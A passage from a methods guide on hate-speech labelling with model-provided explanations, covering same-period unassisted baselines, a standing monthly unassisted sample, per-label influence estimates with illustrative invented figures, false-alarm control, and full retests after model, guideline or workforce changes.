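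This also changes how to read an earlier result. Using majority votes from people with quotations had raised the accuracy of the routed labels from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the assisted round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unassisted votes came from the first wave, so some of the 2 points probably came from practice. When the researchers compared the two again in the later wave, the scores were 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. (People could join more than one condition in that wave, so carry-over might have hidden a small difference.)

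Anyone still using the old baseline of 67.3% would have mistaken the assisted result of 70.0% for an improvement of almost 3 points, when it was 4 points below what the same pool could now do alone. A baseline has to come from the same period as the assisted labels, which is the main reason to keep collecting unassisted ones.

### A routine for production

Before adopting a change, a project should test it against both the current procedure and unassisted labelling, with both correct and incorrect explanations. After that, the project needs a smaller check that runs continuously.

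**A standing share of unassisted labels.** Suppose a project labels 10,000 comments a month, with five assisted labels each, and the model calls 1,000 of them hateful. Each month, software draws 200 comments at random from those the model calls hateful and 200 from the rest. Five people who see no model output label each comment. This adds 2,000 labels to the usual 50,000, or 4%. These labels can also be used in the correction formula described in the last section, as long as the calculation accounts for the oversampling of comments the model calls hateful.

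Annotators who have recently worked with explanations are unsuitable for the unassisted group because that experience may still affect their labels. But a group made up only of new recruits would be less practised than everyone else. It's better to assign new annotators at random to assisted or unassisted work for a fixed period, then compare people who started at the same time.

**An influence estimate for each label.** The invented results below show why one overall figure isn't enough.

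| Model's label | Agree with assistance | Agree without | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 82% | 64% | 18 points |
| Not hateful | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

The explanations sway almost a fifth of annotators on the comments the model calls hateful. But the overall influence, weighted by how often the model uses each label, is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 points, which few people would worry about.

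Drawing equal numbers for each label makes the estimate for the rare one usable. If the difference between assisted and unassisted agreement varies from comment to comment with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for "hateful" is

1.96 × 30 ÷ √200 = 4.2 points

A simple random sample of 400 comments would contain only about 40 that the model calls hateful, and the margin would be 9.3 points. (Both margins are somewhat too narrow, because they ignore the design effect.)

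An influence of 18 points could still be mostly correction, so the project should also send a random subset of the sample to blind adjudication each month and track g and h.

The project should set a limit in advance on how much influence is acceptable for each label. If it checks two labels every month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. When a result is over the limit, the project should therefore test a fresh sample, and change the procedure only if that sample is over the limit too. This reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 6%, but causes a short delay when the problem is real.

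**A full retest after a major change.** The monthly sample contains few wrong explanations, so it would be slow to reveal that a new model's mistakes are more persuasive. Three kinds of change call for the larger test, with extra wrong explanations:

- **The model or its prompt.** Either can alter how often the explanations are right and how convincing they are when wrong. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the project should record the exact version with every label and use a fixed version where it can.
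- **The guidelines.** A new rule can make some gold labels out of date, and the model may keep arguing from the old one. The assisted and unassisted groups need to receive the new guidelines on the same day, or the difference between them will partly reflect who has read the new rule.
- **The workforce.** A new supplier, a move from crowdworkers to specialists or a change in pay can all alter how readily people follow the model. A stable team also changes as it gains experience, so a project should repeat the full test from time to time even if nobody has joined or left.
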